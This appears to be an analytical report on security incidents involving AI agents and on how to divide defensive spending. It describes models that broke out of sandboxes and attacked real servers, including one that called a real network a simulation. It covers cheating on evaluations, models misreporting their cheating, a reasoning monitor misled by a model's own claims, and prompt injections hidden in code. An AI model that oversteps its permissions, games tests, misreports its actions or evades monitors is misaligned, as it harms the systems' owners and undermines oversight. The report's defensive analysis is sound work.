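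Anthropic first thought that the models had believed everything was simulated, but it later changed its mind. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm and attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. It found no coordination, concealment or goals beyond the exercise, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

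| Tests | Internet access | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Blocked, until the agents got around it | Servers at OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| AISI, July 2026 | Allowed | The maintainers of an open-source project, and other AI systems |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 incident | Open by mistake | A public software site and systems that installed software from it |

These models seem to have used whatever means were available in their setting. OpenAI's agents were on a closed network but could reach a package server, so they attacked the server. AISI's agents could already reach the outside world, and their most serious obstacle was a person who had to approve a change. The comparison is loose because the models, tasks and instructions all differed, but it gives little support to the idea that models have a fixed preference for exploits or for manipulation.

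Mythos 5 also misled a monitor, apparently without trying to. When Anthropic ran new monitors over the old transcripts, the type that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that nobody was at risk. The same type caught the other incidents, and a separate type that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught this behavior. But a scheming model might not need an elaborate deception to get past a monitor that takes its reasoning at face value.

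### Rates of cheating and sandbox-breaking

Incidents show that a behavior is possible, but to estimate how common it is, researchers also have to count the runs in which nothing went wrong.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* measures cheating in hacking tests with explicit rules. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules prohibited to reach a shortcut. An AI monitor checked the runs, and AISI considers the results lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

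| Model | Runs in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

All five models tried to cheat on the hacking tests, though nobody had prompted them to. Cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, and AISI thinks training methods matter more. Common methods included searching the internet for answers, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the solution. According to The Decoder, the GPT models mostly did the first two, while the Claude models more often got around the sandbox's restrictions. Most of these methods targeted infrastructure, but the models had been asked to hack and given the tools for it. A model writing a report or answering customers would have different shortcuts available.

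One of AISI's cases resembles the Hugging Face incident on a smaller scale. After a configuration mistake made a task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off an alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

When asked what they had done, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. A developer that relied on a model's own account could therefore miss an attack on the scaffolding even if the model hadn't planned to hide it.

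Newer models do better on some of these measures. Anthropic tested how often its models would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and its successor Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Both rates would presumably be lower in a well-built sandbox. An outside tester saw an intermediate model, Mythos 5.1, exploit a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its limits, and Anthropic rated this as low severity.

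Results also depend heavily on the scenario. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, where the only solution was outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic notes that the newer models did this only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

That makes the 30% hard to interpret, since a model might attack a system that it correctly believes is fake and leave a real one alone. Real systems could still be at risk, because a model can mistake them for fake ones, as Mythos 5 did when it called a real network a simulation and attacked it. The low rate for Mythos 5.2 is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thinks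 this makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict.

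## How to divide defensive effort

A company with money for one more security measure could spend it on securing the software around its agent or on making the agent harder to manipulate. Long before companies had agents, economists studied the simpler question of how much to spend on protecting a single asset.

### When to stop spending

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, argue that a company should keep spending until the next dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss. Let L be the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one. Let v be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the company spends nothing more, and S the chance that it succeeds after the company spends z. The company wants the largest possible value of

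net benefit = (v − S) × L − z

The first dollars buy the most protection, so the net benefit peaks where one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly a dollar.

Suppose a company has a 20% chance of being attacked this year, and an attack would certainly succeed without more spending on security and would cost $2 million. The expected loss is $400,000. In Gordon and Loeb's simplest example, spending z dollars on security lowers an attack's chance of success from v to S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. If α is 0.00001, the company should spend $100,000, which halves the attacker's chance of success and reduces the expected loss by $200,000. Another $100,000 would reduce it by only about $67,000.

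Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of such curves, the best amount to spend is at most about 37% of the expected loss. They left open whether this limit holds for every curve that meets their conditions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* shows that it doesn't, by constructing such a curve for which the best amount is almost 50%. If one technical condition is relaxed, the figure can approach 100%.

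Their other result is more useful for dividing a budget. In one of the two families, extremely vulnerable information isn't worth protecting, because the money barely reduces the danger and would do more good on something moderately vulnerable. So even though attackers will always find some way to manipulate a model, that isn't in itself a reason to spend heavily on preventing manipulation. By the same logic, a company with two layers to protect should move money between them until the last dollar spent on each prevents the same loss.

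The Gordon–Loeb model assumes one decision, one threat, a noncatastrophic loss, and an attacker who doesn't react to the defenses. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who reacts and finds that the defender should generally spend substantially more than the Gordon–Loeb model predicts.

### Weakest links and layers

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses city walls to distinguish three kinds of defense. In a total-effort case, the city's safety depends on the combined work of all the builders. In a weakest-link case, it depends on the lowest point of the wall, where attackers climb over. In a best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

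An AI deployment can depend on its weakest defense in some places and its strongest in others. An attacker who can get the same data from the gateway or from a manipulated agent will look for the weaker of the two. But if an attacker has manipulated an agent and still has to escape its sandbox, a strong enough sandbox can stop the attack. *The Weakest Link Fallacy* rejects the saying about weakest links for this reason, arguing that properly designed systems are over-engineered, like planes and bridges, and are never built as a chain. That is good advice for designers, but some real deployments were chains, including the one at LiteLLM, where a single key that nobody had revoked was enough for an attack to succeed.

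In the earlier hypothetical example, the criminal's exploit works on 90% of targets and repeated manipulation works on 34.5%. If the two are independent, a criminal who tries both gets into about 93% of companies. Making manipulation impossible would reduce this only to 90%, while fixing the software flaw would reduce it to 34.5%. Fixing the flaw is therefore the better first use of money, but after that all the remaining danger comes from manipulation, so the best use of money becomes preventing it.

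Weakest-link problems get worse when several companies share responsibility. Varian found that the participant with the least to gain from security, relative to its cost, determines how secure the whole system is. An agent may depend on a model developer, a gateway maker, several tool suppliers and the company that runs it, and any of them may decide that more security isn't worth the money. Varian proposes a legal standard of care, with each party liable only if it falls short.

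A simulation of ransomware attacks supports a similar policy. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, found that defenders did better when all of them had to spend at least 2% of their resources on security than when each chose the best amount for itself. They estimate that organizations spend about 1% a year. Under their assumptions, spending 1% stops 28% of attacks and spending 2% stops about 52%. The 1% estimate covers all security spending, so it doesn't show how much goes to protecting software and how much to controlling what AI models do.

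### Displacement

Blocking one kind of attack can send attackers to another, an effect criminologists call displacement. When British banks began to require a PIN instead of a signature, fraud in shops fell. But Böhme and Moore (2010) describe how criminals moved to foreign cash machines that didn't check the card's chip, and to purchases made without the card. The banks had expected some of this, but not so quickly. Many later gave customers devices that check the PIN for online payments too.

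Böhme and Moore modeled this pattern. A defender faces 25 possible attacks and has only a rough idea of what each would cost the attacker. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest unblocked attack, as long as it is profitable. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who must choose all protections at the start blocks 12 attacks and earns a 31% return on security spending. A defender who can add protections later blocks nine at first and suffers attacks in 6% of rounds instead of 2%, but earns 53%. A defender can therefore rationally leave some weaknesses alone until someone exploits them.

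That strategy works only if the defender notices the attack and can withstand the damage. Manipulation is often harder to notice than a break-in, so a company that spends nothing until it sees evidence of manipulation may never defend against it. Waiting is also risky against a scheming model that could do irreversible harm the first time. Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own losses, but attackers can use one company's hijacked server to attack others.

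Displacement usually leaves the defender better off, because the attacker's second choice tends to be less profitable. In the invented example, closing the software flaw pushes the criminal towards a method that works on fewer than half as many targets. In Varian's model, an attacker gives up altogether if the defender gets more value for each unit of effort than the attacker does. But bank fraud is only an analogy for AI deployments. The person who attacked Cline tried an ordinary software flaw one day and a prompt injection the next, which is a small piece of direct evidence.

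### The case for ordinary security first

The defensive measures with the longest track record are patching, strong authentication and *least privilege*, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. They also often take little effort. Changing a default password takes minutes and stops every attacker who was relying on it, whatever their goal. Most of the recorded attacks on AI deployments exploited weaknesses that these measures address, such as open gateways and credentials with too much access.

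Even after its own models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication were as important as ever. Least privilege is especially worth the effort because it also limits what a manipulated agent can do.

But patches protect only against flaws that someone has reported. OpenAI had tested the July sandbox, and the agents still got out through previously unknown flaws in the package server. Authentication doesn't help much against manipulation either, because a manipulated agent has already logged in correctly and has permission to do much of what the attacker wants.

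Security also weakens over time. OpenAI warns that gaps appear through human error or several harmless-looking changes made over days or weeks. A human attacker might take months to notice such a gap, but a large group of agents could find it almost immediately. A company that checks its defenses once a year would therefore be much less protected than before.

### The case for working on the model first

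A model that isn't disposed to break out of its sandbox won't search it for flaws. Better model behavior can also prevent harm that no access rule would catch, such as deliberately poor safety research. And if no patch can eliminate manipulation, making the model more resistant may be the only way to protect an agent that must read and act on strangers' messages.

OpenAI has published evidence for this view. After the July attack, it built a test of how often models working on ExploitGym try to compromise systems outside their task. It found that the rate of such attempts could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from an OpenAI product instead of the simpler ones used to evaluate research models. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary and names the product harness as ChatGPT's in one place and Codex's in another.

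This result counts against relying on infrastructure alone. A stronger sandbox makes break-in attempts less likely to succeed, but here the model made far fewer attempts. A company that spent its whole budget on containment could be defending against a hundred times as many attempts as it needs to. The improvement also didn't require retraining. The harness and system prompt are part of the scaffolding, so the cheapest way to improve a model's behavior may be to change the software and instructions around it.

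The result is far from a guarantee. "Can drop" may describe the best case, and the figure combines the effects of the harness and the prompt. If the rate fell from 5% of agents to 0.05%, a run with 20,000 agents would still include about ten that tried to break out, and any that succeeded could tell the others. A system prompt is also only text, so an injection may get the model to ignore it, and a scheming model could follow it until disobedience looked worthwhile.

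A well-behaved model does not stop someone who has stolen the keys to its gateway. Manipulation can't be patched away, which is a reason both for and against spending on resistance to it. Ordinary security can't solve the problem, but each dollar spent on resistance may achieve less than its advocates hope. By Gordon and Loeb's reasoning, the money might do more good if it were spent on limiting the damage.

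### The case for assuming the model will fail

David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends designing systems on the assumption that prompt injection will sometimes work. He prefers safeguards that limit what the system can do and don't depend on a language model. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, the task may not suit a language model.

Under a rule that came out of an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model's privileges should drop to the level of whoever supplied the information it is processing. An agent that reads email from strangers should have only the tools a stranger could be trusted with. With that restriction, Cline's agent could have read the malicious report but not run the attacker's code.

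Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, researchers at the AI Now Institute, asked agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to check an untrusted codebase for security problems. Instructions hidden in the code got the agents to run malicious commands on the user's machine, despite the agents' existing safeguards. The institute advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data and can also run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. It also advises against using agents for cyber defense, national security or critical infrastructure.

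A demonstration like this proves that an attack is possible but doesn't show that it happens often. AI Now's rule would also exclude most coding agents, including one that works on a disposable machine with no credentials or network access, where an attacker would gain little. But AI Now's skepticism about human approval seems justified, because people who have to approve hundreds of requests in a hurry may stop reading them. OpenAI's *auto-review* feature instead has a second model check any tool call that needs extra permissions, then block it or ask the user. In preliminary tests on records of the July attack, OpenAI found that the feature would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

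The biggest objection to strict limits is that they make agents less useful. A personal assistant may have to read a stranger's email and then add a meeting to its owner's private calendar. If reading the email reduces its privileges to the stranger's, it can't add the meeting. The owner could approve the meeting by hand, but an assistant that needs approval for everything saves little time.

AI companies may also have strong reasons to remove limits. Redwood Research points out that keeping workers on separate computers usually improves security but wastes computing power. People accept the waste because it saves them time, but AI workers might be able to coordinate their use of one shared machine. A company that shared machines for efficiency could lose the ability to track what one agent passes to another. But AI workers could work under detailed permission rules that people would find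 unbearable.

Finally, limits are software and can fail too, as the package server did in July, so planning only for the model to fail is not enough.

### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI combined these approaches after July. Its new network rules cover both direct and indirect routes to the internet. High-risk work can't use either, although some of this work may use a cached copy of internet content. Programs also can't change their own network boundaries.

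Untrusted code now has to run in a virtual-machine sandbox. Separate network controls protect the sandbox and the computing cluster around it, so a failure in one set shouldn't open the other. OpenAI recommends several overlapping controls for every security objective, covering prevention, detection and damage limitation. These controls have to be independent in practice. Before July, many of the research sandboxes shared a credential for the package server, so separating the sandboxes didn't give the server separate protection.

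Monitoring has changed just as much. OpenAI now requires it to cover the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training and evaluations with tools. Staff should get an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting serious trouble. If they can't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they have to pause the work. This change matters because in June staff investigated an alert and let the agents continue. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if that system goes down.

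OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behavior, and a future problem may look different.

The alignment training targets the habits behind the attack, which earlier training had sometimes rewarded. Models now earn rewards for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and OpenAI's graders increasingly check how a model finished a task as well as whether it did. Other exercises teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents and to stay within their permissions even when they find an exposed password.

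To do all this, OpenAI moved staff to safety and security work, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the ongoing burden as a "substantial safety overhead".

In October OpenAI went further and ended internet access for frontier models during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It then had its strongest models attack the new containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI is better off learning this from a test than from another incident, but the findings are also a reason not to rely on containment alone.

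The right mix of defenses also depends on the stage of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* emphasizes containing a model during research, testing its alignment and monitoring it closely when staff use it, and protecting against both misuse and misalignment after release. During research, a model may not have completed its alignment training, so developers have to rely more on the sandbox.

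### Cheaper exploits on both sides

AI helps attackers find flaws, but it also helps defenders find them first. The next table uses the Gordon–Loeb example to illustrate how much depends on who adopts the tools. All the numbers are invented. AI makes an attack certain instead of 20% likely, and in the last row it also makes each dollar of security spending ten times as effective.

| Situation | Best amount to spend | Chance that an attack succeeds | Spending plus expected loss |
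|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100,000 | 50% | $300,000 |
| Only attackers use AI | $347,000 | 22% | $794,000 |
| Both sides use AI | $131,000 | 7% | $273,000 |

A company that keeps its old methods is much worse off, while one that adopts the new tools is slightly better off than before, even though someone is now certain to attack it. The middle row is probably closer to most companies' situation in the short run, because owners are slow to install patches. OpenAI expects criminals to copy the kind of cooperating agents that attacked Hugging Face and considers this a near-term threat to ordinary companies.

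In the long run, defenders have some advantages. A software maker can search its own code before release, and one repair can protect every customer who installs it. Defenders also benefit from better information. In Böhme and Moore's model, a defender who is very uncertain about the attacker's costs blocks only three attacks at the start and suffers attacks in a third of all rounds, while one with perfect information blocks 11 and suffers none. Automated testing could bring companies closer to perfect information by revealing which weaknesses an attacker would find easiest to use.

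The supply of flaws may not run out, though, because companies keep writing new software and changing their settings. Using an agent to search outside code for flaws also conflicts with AI Now's advice, because the agent has to read untrusted text and usually run programs. This makes the defender's best tool a target for prompt injection. A company can reduce this risk by giving the agent a disposable machine with no credentials.

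If AI makes ordinary software flaws rarer, manipulation will account for more of the remaining danger. It would then make sense to shift effort gradually from fixing software to limiting what agents can do and improving their behavior. For now, a company whose gateway still has its factory password would do better to change that first, since it takes much less effort.

### Matching measures to the attacker

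The table suggests where to direct defensive effort first against each adversary. The entries are judgments based on the adversaries' goals and positions, and the evidence is much better for criminals than for the other adversaries.

| Adversary | Spend first on | Main danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Changing default passwords, fast patching, cancelling exposed keys, and limiting agents that read outside text | A new flaw in popular software |
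| State | Independent layers, separated networks, and decoy credentials that reveal an intruder | A patient attacker with several zero-days |
| Insider | Limiting the agent to the permissions of the person asking, a second approver, and logs that neither can edit | Misuse of access that the person really needs |
| Scheming model | Monitoring of reasoning and actions, containment, alignment training, and a fast way to stop it | Sabotage that looks like ordinary mistakes |

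A company defending against a state should assume that at least one layer will fail. Faster patching still helps, because it forces the attacker to use an expensive zero-day instead of a published flaw, but it won't stop someone willing to pay for one. Decoys are useful because a state usually wants to stay hidden.

To defend against an insider, an agent like the one in the firewall-log example should first check whether the employee asking it to delete the logs has permission to do so.

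The proposal to rank weaknesses by whether using them would be worth the risk of discovery makes much difference for only one adversary in the table, the scheming model. This is also the adversary for which a company should be most careful about who writes and runs the defenses, since copies of the model may share its goals.

Most companies that use agents can choose a model with good test results, write a careful system prompt and restrict the agent's tools, but only the developer can change how the model was trained. The developer can't cancel a customer's leaked key. Much of the defensive effort is therefore divided between companies, and each has to do the part that the others can't.
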